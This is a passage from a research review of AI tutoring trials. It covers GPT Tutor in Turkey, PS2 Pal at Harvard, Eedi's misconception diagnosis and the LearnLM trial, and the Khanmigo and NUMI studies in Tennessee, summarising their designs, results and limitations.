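GPT Tutor's students did better on the exam than GPT Base's, but only about as well as classmates who had practised with a textbook. Switching to GPT Tutor might therefore help a school whose students already practise with an open chatbot, but these results give no reason to expect higher exam scores where students practise without AI. The trial was also large enough that it is unlikely to have missed a useful gain. The margin of error for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam runs from about three marks below the no-AI group to two marks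 above it, and two marks is less than 0.1 SD.

One explanation is that the tutor still did much of the problem-solving for students. Its hints could include the next step, and students could keep guessing until it accepted an answer. They had a reason to try this because their practice scores counted towards their grades. Researchers saw similar guessing and clicking through hints with the geometry tutor.

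Another explanation is that practising with a textbook was already fairly effective. Those students got most of the problems wrong, but they had just heard the teacher's review and had to think for themselves. GPT Tutor also didn't give students the full solution, even if they never found it themselves, whereas in productive failure students always get a full explanation after they struggle.

Students may also have lost interest once the tutor refused to give them answers, although the usage records suggest otherwise. Students spent about two minutes longer per session with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base, where the average was 15.5 minutes. They also sent GPT Tutor more messages per problem, and the number rose as they gained experience with it. But the textbook group has no such records, and a student may keep typing to finish graded work without caring much about the mathematics.

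The trial can't show which safeguard removed the harm, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions and notes. The evidence of copying suggests that withholding answers mattered more. Adding a third chatbot that had the teachers' material but could give answers would have tested this directly.

### A first lesson in physics at Harvard

A trial at Harvard, also in autumn 2023, did find a gain. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues built a tutor called PS2 Pal for an introductory physics course, tested it with 194 students and published the results in 2025. The trial used a crossover design with two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, over two weeks. Each student studied one topic with the tutor at home and the other in class, and the two halves of the course did this in opposite orders. Because every student had both kinds of lesson, stable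 differences in ability between students could not explain the result.

The class was a demanding comparison. According to the broadcaster KQED, Kestin teaches by active learning, in which students work on problems together and get feedback, with short explanations after some trial and error. Even so, students' scores rose about twice as much over a lesson with the tutor as over a lesson in class, and the students typically took less time with the tutor.

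Kestin's team instructed PS2 Pal to reveal solutions one step at a time. They wrote out the solution to each problem in advance so that the tutor didn't have to work out the physics. KQED reports that they also told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and gave it the feedback notes Kestin planned to use in class. A student who couldn't find the first step could therefore see it and try the second, whereas a student using GPT Tutor might never see a complete solution.

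The Harvard team attribute the gain largely to "personalized feedback on demand", in a passage that Edutopia quotes. The trial can't isolate the effect of that feedback, because students with the tutor also worked at home and at their own pace, while the class moved at one speed. Some of them might have learned nearly as much from the same problems and written solutions without a chatbot. A trial of NUMI, a guarded tutor used in Tennessee schools, is a closer comparison because the other group used the same software without AI.

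Students took the final test straight after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show what they remembered a week later. With one lesson per student, it also can't show whether the benefit would last after the novelty wore off. Harvard students who choose physics are probably more willing than most teenagers to think about a hint when they could ask for the answer.

The two trials also gave their tutors different jobs. In Turkey, the teacher had already explained the topic and the chatbot helped with practice, where a student gets less practice each time the tutor supplies a step the student could have found. At Harvard, the tutor gave students what Harvard Gazette (2024) calls their "first substantial introduction to challenging material", so it had more to explain. The results are compatible, but neither shows that a tutor would do as well in the other job. Kestin told Harvard Gazette (2025)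 that there are some places where putting AI in the classroom is not effective.

### Knowledge prepared before the student arrived

Neither tutor needed the student to ask a good question. Before the first message, people who knew the subject had decided what the student should work on, solved the problem, and written down what to say about it. In Turkey, teachers had also listed likely mistakes, so if a student wrote that the slope was 2, the tutor could recognize that they had read off the number in front of x, even if the student didn't know anything was wrong.

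The teachers' list served the same purpose as BUGGY's catalogue, but GPT-4 could work from a sentence of advice and might handle a mistake that wasn't listed. The teachers still had to prepare notes for every problem, and a note about a wrong slope helped only after the student had given a slope.

Bastani and colleagues did not measure how often GPT Tutor identified a mistake correctly, so its students' exam results can't show whether it diagnosed mistakes badly or diagnosed them well and then helped too much.

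### Newer models and unaided performance

GPT-4 is now out of date, and newer models rarely get school mathematics wrong. But the evidence of copying suggests that fixing GPT Base's errors would not have removed the harm in Turkey and could have made it worse, because students are more tempted to copy from a chatbot that is always right.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this with GPT-5 in three online experiments with 1,222 adults. They gave the model the correct solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get an accurate reply. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

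| Experiment | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying. The check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.2 SD. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that AI makes people give up is less consistent than the evidence that it makes them solve fewer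 problems.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% for people who never had AI, and the result for hints in Turkey was similar. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning, even though the groups had similar scores at the start. Everyone took the final test immediately, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts even until the next day.

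Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, cover a much longer period. They used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county, and compared how scores changed among students who started using AI and among those who never did. After about six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18% and average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Among students who had used AI for two years or more, scores were 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

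Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so something else may have changed when they started. Losing interest in school, for example, might lead a student both to copy homework and to do worse on exams. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the two groups had nearly identical scores beforehand, and that a fall of 20% within six months was extremely rare among students who didn't use AI. The size of the effect is still hard to explain. They estimate that faster homework cut total study time by only 5 or 6%, so they suspect students were handing other schoolwork to AI as well.

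The losses were mostly among students who finished their homework unusually fast. AI users who spent as long on it as non-users had similar exam scores and higher homework scores. This is a third case in which students who used AI without skipping the work showed no harm and no clear gain, though again the students chose for themselves how to use it. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, found no overall change in exam performance when students studied with AI. Students who pasted more practice questions into the chatbot attempted more questions but did worse on the final exam.

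Students can also learn more with a general chatbot than without one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test of facts and concepts, and the advantage remained a week later. The chatbot had no instructions to withhold anything. Like the Harvard students, these undergraduates were new to the material, so an explanation gave them knowledge they didn't have. The students in Turkey already had the teacher's explanation and needed to practise using it, but GPT Base let them avoid that practice.

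## Diagnosis and supervised tutoring by language models on Eedi

The teachers in Turkey had to write notes on likely mistakes for every practice problem. Eedi, a mathematics platform used in hundreds of British secondary schools, stores similar knowledge about mistakes in the answer options of its questions. Its library holds more than 60,000 questions, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and Eedi.

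### Wrong options that point to a misconception

Eedi calls these diagnostic questions. Each has one correct option and three wrong ones, and each wrong option is meant to attract students who hold a particular misconception. Here is a constructed example that asks for 1/4 + 1/5:

| Option | What a student who chooses it probably did |
|---|---|
| 9/20 | Used the correct method |
| 2/9 | Added the numerators and added the denominators |
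| 2/20 | Found a common denominator but left the numerators unchanged |
| 1/20 | Multiplied the fractions |

A student who picks 2/9 gives the platform useful information without writing anything. The platform can then show a hint written for that option or open a chat. The chat tutor already has the question, the student's choice and the likely misconception, so the student doesn't have to ask for help or explain what is wrong.

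BUGGY searched its library of bugs after a pupil had finished a test. Eedi's question writers match wrong answers to misconceptions in advance, which makes the diagnosis instant but limits it to three possibilities per question. The diagnosis also relies on a single click. Eedi's *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* acknowledges that students can choose wrong options because of slips, guessing or disengagement. A student who clicks at random has a three-in-four chance of choosing an option linked to a misconception they may not hold.

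### Reading the misconception from a conversation

In February 2026, Eedi's researchers published a method for diagnosing students from what they write to a tutor, since a conversation offers more evidence than a clicked answer. They used 922 chats that students had with human tutors after answering a question wrong. After each chat, the tutor had recorded how likely the student was to have a specific misconception, and the researchers kept only the chats in which the tutor was confident.

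Those chats involved 546 different misconceptions, fewer than two chats for each, which was too few for a program to learn to recognize every one. The researchers therefore tested whether the method could identify misconceptions that did not appear in the training chats.

The method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the question, the student's answer and the chat, and writes a short guess at the misconception.
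2. A smaller model converts the guess and every misconception in the library into lists of numbers. The program then picks the closest matches by cosine, as AutoTutor did with its expected points.
3. A language model reads those candidates and ranks them by meaning. The top one is the diagnosis.

In one case, the guess was that the student ignored the carried digit in column addition. The matching library entry described a student who does not add one to the preceding digit when two digits sum to ten or more. The second stage relies heavily on shared wording, so it ranked a different misconception first, and the third stage corrected the order. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model, the third stage moved the right misconception to first place in 73 of 229 cases, sometimes from as low as tenth.

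The three-stage method beat three simpler ones. The first matched keywords, and the second compared the chat directly with the library, without a guess. The third gave Claude the chat and all 546 misconceptions and asked for the ten most likely. Even keyword matching put the right misconception first more often than Claude did, probably because Claude handled such a long list badly.

The researchers got the best results by further training Qwen 2.5, a small open model, on the tutors' labels. Schools could run a model of that size on their own computers, which would keep children's conversations off outside servers.

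Two diagnoses can still be worded similarly but describe different mistakes. In one chat about adding fractions, the trained model predicted that the student had added the numerators and the denominators, while the tutor had recorded that the student forgot to change the numerators. In the example above, the first mistake gives 2/9 and the second gives 2/20. A student who answers 2/9 may not know that the pieces have to be the same size, whereas one who answers 2/20 seems to know this but has missed a step.

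The tutors' labels are also uncertain, because human tutors often miss incorrect ideas. Eedi's tutors were experienced and could see which option the student had chosen, but a model that agrees with a tutor may still be repeating the tutor's mistake. The method also uses a whole conversation, whereas a tutor needs the diagnosis near the start. Eedi wants to find inputs that take less of the student's time.

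### How often models name the right misconception

In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested the three-stage method on 220 examples of 55 algebra misconceptions. They also had five open models choose directly from the 55 misconceptions. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the three-stage method |
|---|---|---|
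| Mistral-7B | 8% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 52% |

The method helped the weakest model most and did not help the strongest, which still misdiagnosed almost half the examples. These are small models, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. Training also matters. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* reports 84% accuracy on middle-school algebra misconceptions for a specially trained model smaller than any of these five, compared with 68% for a leading general model. The tests may have differed in difficulty, but a tutor that relies on a general model's first guess will probably be wrong quite often.

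Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at judging whether students' answers in a mixed set of tutoring dialogues were right or wrong, but the worst at naming misconceptions. When the models saw the whole conversation instead of only the last reply, they called 80% of answers wrong on average, up from 56%, and recognized only 20% of the correct answers, down from 44%.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis improved the tutoring. The same five models tutored simulated students, played by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in 106 scenarios. The simulated students solved a new problem afterwards in 77% of cases when the researchers gave the tutor the true misconception, 81% when they gave it a wrong one, and 79% when they gave it no diagnosis. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

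This resembles what Sleeman and colleagues found with human algebra tutors in the 1980s, but it may have another explanation. A simulated student may drop a false rule after any sensible conversation, when a real student would keep it. The wrong diagnoses were also of the same broad type as the true ones, so the tutors may have given suitable help anyway. At the least, the result is no evidence that these models used the diagnosis they received.

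### Wrong reasoning behind a right answer

All of these methods begin diagnosis only after a wrong answer, so they miss students who get the right answer for the wrong reason. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) names this problem and gives the example of a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

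They analyzed 20,964 responses to 15 Eedi questions, in which students had chosen an option and written a short explanation. Expert raters had judged that 343 of the responses, or 1.6%, combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning. Two questions accounted for 71% of these:

| Question | Responses with a correct answer but flawed reasoning | How a student can get it right by accident |
|---|---|---|
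| (−8) − (−5) | 138 | Take 5 from 8 and make the result negative |
| A/10 = 9/15 | 107 | Take 3 from 9 to get 6, or cross-multiply without understanding the proportion |

Other procedural questions did not have this problem. For example, a student who misunderstands the equation 2*y* = 24 is unlikely to get *y* = 12. The problem therefore came from the particular numbers in the two questions, and a question writer can find it by checking whether any known error gives the correct answer.

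The constructed question about 1/4 + 1/5 has the same flaw. A student could get the correct answer, 9/20, by adding the denominators to get the top number and multiplying them to get the bottom one. This method works whenever both numerators are 1. On 2/3 + 1/5 it gives 8/15 instead of 13/15, so that question would be a better test.

Imran and Bulathwela then checked whether models could spot flawed reasoning in the students' explanations. They used 61 responses, held back from training, in which the answer was correct but the reasoning was flawed.

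| Model | Flawed reasoning detected | Sound reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, trained on Eedi responses | 57% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 94% |

T5-small identified wrong answers almost perfectly, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would think it worked well. When it missed flawed reasoning, it tended to give more weight to the student's answer than to the explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was much better at detecting flawed reasoning, but with only 61 cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 91%. Letting it reason for longer slightly reduced its overall accuracy.

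Flawed reasoning behind correct answers is rare, so even a fairly accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. In a follow-up with a larger test set, Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, tested Gemma 4, an open Google model that runs on ordinary computers. It detected 84% of the flawed reasoning but also accused 18% of the students who had reasoned correctly. In 1,000 typical responses, about 600 are correct with sound reasoning and 16 are correct with flawed reasoning:

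false alarms = 0.18 × 600 = 108

real detections = 0.84 × 16 ≈ 13

That is about eight false alarms for each real detection. Giving the model a mark scheme with the expected reasoning helped to limit false alarms. Without it, the model found just as much flawed reasoning but also flagged 25% of the students who had reasoned correctly.

The follow-up also let the model answer that an explanation needed clarification. This option is sensible because the explanations averaged 16 words and some gave too little to judge. Imran and Bulathwela propose that the tutor ask another question in doubtful cases before alerting a teacher. It could ask about the step the student left out, or set a similar problem on which the suspected rule gives a wrong answer. For the student who answered −3, that problem is (−5) − (−8).

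They argue that false alarms do little harm in this design because explaining their reasoning is good practice for all students. But Gemma 4 accepted only 62% of the sound explanations as clear, so more than a third of students who reasoned correctly would get an extra question. The model wrote follow-up questions for seven test cases, but no students have answered them. Experience with live tutoring on Eedi suggests many students would find the extra questions annoying.

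### A trial with a tutor checking every message

The Google and Eedi team tested a language-model tutor with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools, from 13 May to 30 June 2025. The model was LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, Eedi intervened automatically.

The researchers randomised the help at two levels. They first assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. Each time a student in the tutoring group made a mistake, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human tutor checking its messages. Because the same student could have both kinds of session, differences between students are less of a problem for that comparison.

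LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong option, and an explanation of the misconception linked to that option. Its instructions were to ask one short question at a time, guide the student to find the mistake, and never give the answer. The suggested checks of a confused student's understanding were less promising. One was "Are you feeling more confident with this?", which has the same weakness as "Do you understand?"

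Seventeen experienced teachers tutored the students and checked the model's drafts. They could approve, edit or replace each draft before the student saw it, and had to be willing to send the result as their own. They approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share was 76.4% when counting drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

The table shows how often students answered correctly after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

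| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65% (64–67) | 91% (89–94) | 93% (90–95) |
| Any later question in the unit | 87% (86–88) | 95% (93–97) | 95% (93–97) |
| First question of the next unit | 56% (54–58) | 61% (56–65) | 66% (61–71) |

Both kinds of tutoring helped students correct their answers to the original question much more than a hint did. That is a weak test of learning, because the student had just discussed the question and only three options remained. The first question of the next unit is more informative, because the unit covered a new topic that built on the last one and students answered the question before receiving any help with it.

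On that question, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a session with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor alone. The credible interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the Google and Eedi team put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the estimate is based on about 700 sessions with at most 74 students, and repeated sessions with one student provide less information than sessions with different students.

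The evidence that supervised LearnLM beat written hints is stronger, with an advantage of 10.1 points (interval 4.6 to 15.4). However, the researchers counted a session as a hint if the student cancelled the chat before the first message. Students who cancel may be less interested in the work, which would make tutoring look better than it was. Cancellations should affect the comparison between human tutors and LearnLM much less, because students didn't know which they would get.

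These results are all short-term. The analysis included the next unit only if the student started it on the same day, so the trial does not show what students remembered a week later. Because students switched between human and LearnLM sessions, the trial also can't show the effect of working with only one of them for a whole term.

### What the checking teachers changed

Teachers most often changed a draft because of its pace, which accounted for 44% of the edits. LearnLM often kept asking questions after the student had found the answer, and the teacher cut the questioning short. All five teachers interviewed raised this problem. One said that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest, so she had to override the model. About a third of the edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and a fifth changed its tone.

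These edits make the result on the next topic harder to interpret. LearnLM's questions may have helped students understand the idea well enough to use it again, as the teachers' praise for them suggests. One teacher said she had aimed to identify the misconception herself, whereas LearnLM's drafts asked students what had made them think an answer was right. But the students received both LearnLM's persistent questioning and a teacher's judgement about when to stop, and either could have produced the gain. Some teachers also borrowed LearnLM's questions, and if they used them when tutoring alone, the trial would understate the difference.

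### What supervision leaves unknown

Without supervision, LearnLM would have sent students the quarter of its drafts that teachers changed. If those changes had been spread at random, 23% of five-message chats would have reached the student entirely in LearnLM's words. The true share is probably higher, since difficult chats tend to need several edits, but a single change can affect everything that follows. When a teacher let a frustrated student move on, the student never saw LearnLM's next question, and the trial can't show how many such students would have given up if the questions had continued.

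The error rate has a similar limitation. The teachers reported five factual errors and no harmful content, which the Google and Eedi team give as an error rate of 0.1% of all drafts. But the count comes from the teachers' review, after the trial, of the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so it leaves out any error that a teacher failed to notice and approved. Teachers sometimes handled several chats at once, so they could have missed some errors, although a large number seems unlikely.

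Students might also put in less effort or try harder to extract the answer if they knew that no person was reading their messages. Students in the study knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of session. LearnLM used a human name, and its instructions included telling a rude student that they were "speaking to a real person", which was partly true because a teacher checked every message.

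The trial also did not test whether LearnLM could find a misconception on its own, because Eedi supplied one with each wrong option. If a student had clicked 2/9 by accident, LearnLM would have started with the wrong diagnosis, but the teacher could have noticed from the student's replies. An AI tutor working alone would have to detect the mistake itself, and the small models that Lee and colleagues tested were poor at similar judgements.

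In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a system that gives the human tutor a larger role. The tutor leads the conversation and can ask a language model for suggested replies, then use, edit or ignore them. The randomised trial included about 900 tutors and 1,800 school students in the United States. Students whose tutors had access to the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with access asked more guiding questions and gave away the answer less often. The larger gain for lower-rated tutors suggests that the model supplied some of the skill they lacked, but tutors still had to recognise when a student needed help and decide which suggestion to send.

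## Khanmigo and NUMI in Tennessee schools

Eedi could open a chat as soon as a student made a mistake, and a teacher checked every message. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons and practice, launched its tutor Khanmigo in March 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4. For most of the next three years, students had to open a chat themselves and ask for help, and no teacher approved Khanmigo's replies before students saw them.

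Two experiments in the Hamilton County, Tennessee, school district, which includes Chattanooga, tested AI tutors that worked with students directly, without a person in between. One tested Khanmigo over two school years. The other lasted a single lesson and tested NUMI, a tutor that starts helping when a student gets a problem wrong. Philip Oreopoulos, an economist at the University of Toronto, worked on both.

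### Two years with a tutor one click away

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a randomised trial in 18 middle schools. Students who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend that session practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other practice software. Counting each grade in each school separately, 28 grades got Khanmigo and 25 did not.

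Students with Khanmigo saw a chat icon beside each problem, and buttons for ready-made requests such as "Help me check my answer." Once a student wrote or clicked something, the tutor replied with hints and questions about the problem but did not give the answer.

Averaged over two years, students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more in mathematics per school year than students in the other grades, a marginally significant difference. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and about 0.08 SD in the second. An effect of 0.08 SD would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to above about 53% of it.

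These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed many of the students who had gained the most. In the second year, students in the Khanmigo grades were scheduled for sessions about 61% of the time, so the implied effect of taking part all year is roughly 0.084 ÷ 0.61 = 0.14 SD. The true figure is lower if students kept benefiting after they left.

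### Separating the tutor from the practice

Oreopoulos and Low do not credit this gain to Khanmigo, because the students who got the tutor also got a different kind of practice. These students spent about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, which used their test scores to choose problems at the right level. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

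Practice alone could explain the result. Eames and others studied Khan Academy without Khanmigo and estimated that an hour of practice raises scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in the classes that used the time most efficiently. Students in the Tennessee trial practised for an average of 10.8 hours in the second year, which gives these predictions:

average class: 10.8 × 0.0047 = 0.05 SD

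most efficient classes: 10.8 × 0.0086 = 0.09 SD

The actual second-year effect, 0.08 SD, falls between them. The tutor could account for some of it, since Eames and others found smaller gains per hour among weaker students, the group the remedial sessions served. The margin of error is also wide, from almost zero to 0.16 SD.

Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the Khanmigo grades. Those who mastered more skills per week improved more. Students who chatted with Khanmigo more often also improved slightly more, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered. That is weaker evidence against the tutor than it seems, because if a chat helps a student master a skill, accounting for skills mastered hides the benefit. Students who chat more may also be having more trouble. A better reason to doubt that Khanmigo contributed much is that students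 rarely used it.

### What students sent to Khanmigo

For the second year, the researchers matched students' messages with their work on each exercise. The records cover 563 students and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. More than half of these sessions included a mistake.

Almost every student (96%) sent Khanmigo at least one message, so they knew it was there. But the median student messaged it on only 33% of the days they practised, in 14% of all exercise sessions, and in 17% of sessions with a mistake. Getting something wrong therefore made little difference to whether a student asked for help. The most active tenth of students messaged Khanmigo in at least half of their sessions with a mistake, and the least active tenth in fewer than 4%.

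Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages into five types using fixed rules and a language model. The examples are paraphrases from their paper.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a ready-made request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
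| Low effort | 12.6% | "idk", or a request for the answer |
| Off task | 9.3% | A request for a joke |

A tutor that asks questions invites bare answers, so a short reply may not mean that a student is making little effort. In one exchange, a student entered 48 and Khanmigo asked how they got it. The student replied "6 x 8", which was enough to show which step was missing. Khanmigo pointed out that this gives the area of a rectangle and asked what comes next for a triangle. BUGGY diagnosed pupils from less information than this reply gave. Oreopoulos and Low say they cannot tell from their data which students were doing as little as possible and which were simply answering the question.

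The "low effort" label is uncertain too, because "idk" can mean as many things as "I don't get it". One student in this category told Khanmigo to give them the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in redoing it. The student could explain themselves but saw nothing to gain from understanding the mistake.

The clicks suggest that phrasing a question was not the only barrier. Students could get help by pressing a button, but they didn't press it in most sessions where they made a mistake. Researchers had seen the same avoidance with the geometry tutor's hint button two decades earlier.

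Having to open the chat was not the main barrier either. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default shortly after the page loaded. The researchers found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, either overall or after mistakes, or in how many messages they sent once they started. Because they compared usage before and after the change, something else could have hidden a small effect. An open window saves students a click, but they still have to decide that they want help.

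### Khan Academy's explanation and redesign

Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, had reached a similar view before the trial's results came out. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said of Khanmigo in Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* (April 2026). He compared it to sitting at the back of a class and waiting for students to come to him for help, which only a few would do.

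Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, puts more weight on how students ask questions. She told Chalkbeat that "students aren't great at asking questions well", and that an AI tutor can respond only to what they ask. In the interview *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?* (Hess, 2025), she describes seeing many chats in which students answer "I don't know" or "Bro, IDK". She attributes some of these to a lack of effort, but adds that some students can't tell what they know and what they need help with.

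Teachers can make it easier for students to ask for help. DiCerbo describes a science teacher who worked out some useful question openings with her class and put them on printed cards on students' desks. The cards may help a student who has a rough idea of what is wrong, but they are less useful to one who has noticed only that the answer is marked red. DiCerbo gives no figures on whether the cards improved learning.

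Outside supervised sessions, even fewer students use the tutor. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. In the Tennessee trial, required practice time got nearly all students to try the tutor, but not to use it when they made mistakes. Encouragement from people may not be enough either. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* describes a Stanford study of a different AI tutor, one for reading, in which human tutors who offered motivation and support raised use by only one to four minutes a week. The goal had been two 30-minute sessions.

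Khan Academy responded by redesigning Khanmigo to start the conversation. Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* explains that if students had to stop work and open a separate chat, many would keep guessing, stall or give up practising. The tutor now appears while students are working and offers help without waiting for what Khan Academy calls "the perfect question". Its help depends on whether the student has made an attempt yet and whether the skill is new to them. It also has data on which earlier skills the student has mastered, so it can suggest going back to one.

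Khan adds in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the tutor now prompts students to explain how they arrived at an answer. Students can do this without having a question of their own, but they can also ignore the prompt.

Khan Academy planned to give the new version to all its partner districts in summer 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended, so the trial's results apply only to the old version. To judge its changes, Khan Academy checks whether students can solve the next problem on the same skill without help right after tutoring. It calls its early findings promising. Copying is less useful for solving a new problem than for correcting the original answer, but the test still comes immediately after tutoring.

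### How NUMI steps in

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a tutor that starts the conversation. Computer science students and recent graduates, mostly from the University of Toronto, built the NUMI platform for the project. In late March 2026, almost 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 used it for one mathematics lesson of about 50 minutes, and 6,327 of them took an unaided test a week later. Whole classes took part this time, including students who were doing well.

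Each student watched a short video on one of two topics and then worked through two exercises. The platform randomly assigned whether each student got an AI tutor and, separately, whether they had to answer three problems in a row correctly before moving on. The researchers hoped this rule would give students a reason to use help well. Without it, a student who made a mistake could skip ahead and lose nothing by ignoring the explanation, like the one who told Khanmigo there was no point in trying again.

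Students without AI saw a written solution after a wrong answer. Those with AI could get three kinds of help.

| When the help comes | Who starts it | What the tutor does |
|---|---|---|
| Before an attempt | The student, by pressing "Help me get started" | Introduces the first step and asks the student to choose between the right idea and a likely misconception |
| After a wrong answer | The tutor | Names the likely mistake and goes through the solution step by step, with a question at each step |
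| After the solution appears | The student, by selecting a step | Explains the idea behind that step |

In a constructed example, a student solves 3x + 4 = x + 10 and answers 1.5. The correct answer is 3, and a student gets 1.5 by adding the x from the right-hand side to 3x instead of subtracting it. NUMI's instructions call for three short messages. In the first, NUMI should name this likely mistake. In the second, it should say to subtract x from both sides, without giving the result. In the third, it should ask the student to do part of that step, such as working out what is left of 3x.

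Later questions might ask for a yes or no, a choice between options, or a single number or word. If the student gets the same step wrong three times, the tutor explains that step. The student can also skip the walkthrough. After the first mistake, students alternated between these walkthroughs and reviewing the written solution, so they did not have to have a full conversation every time.

This design requires very little from a student who can't describe their confusion. A wrong answer triggers help, and the student can continue by choosing an option. But the instructions don't always follow this approach. Some steps end with "Does this make sense?", which is as poor a test as "Do you understand?" And when a student reviewing the solution answers no, the tutor must ask which part feels unclear before explaining further. Students who need the tutor to start the conversation may not know which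 part that is.

Students did use the help. Those who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs and pressed "Help me get started" twice, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics.

### Better recovery at a slower pace

The benefit was clearest just after a student made a mistake. The table covers students working under the three-in-a-row rule and counts each mistake in the first exercise separately.

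| After a mistake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Next attempt correct | 32% | 40% |
| Further attempts needed to get one right | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes needed to get one right | 5.3 | 8.2 |

Students with the tutor needed fewer attempts but more time, as they were answering its questions between attempts.

This comparison includes only students who made mistakes, and the tutor affected who made them, so it is not quite randomised. Students with AI were more likely to get the first problem right (47% against 41%), before any walkthrough could have started. This was probably because of the "Help me get started" button. The button could also have helped them on the problem after a mistake, so Oreopoulos and colleagues estimated how much of the better recovery it could explain.

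The button could account for most of the tutor's 4-point advantage on the second problem among students who made a mistake on the first. Among students who made a mistake on the second problem, those with AI were 9 points more likely to get the third one right. That advantage was still 6 points under the researchers' most pessimistic assumptions, so the walkthroughs probably helped as well.

After their first mistake, students with AI were more likely than those without it to get the next attempt right, but less likely to go on to three correct answers in a row (57% against 62%). Many may have run out of time, since they took longer and the lesson length was fixed.

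The next table compares all four groups. The last column combines the two test questions on the topic each student had practised.

| Group | Problems attempted in the first exercise | Minutes between first and last attempt | Got three in a row | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no rule | 5.2 | 9.0 | 30% | 39% |
| AI only | 4.2 | 10.6 | 28% | 37% |
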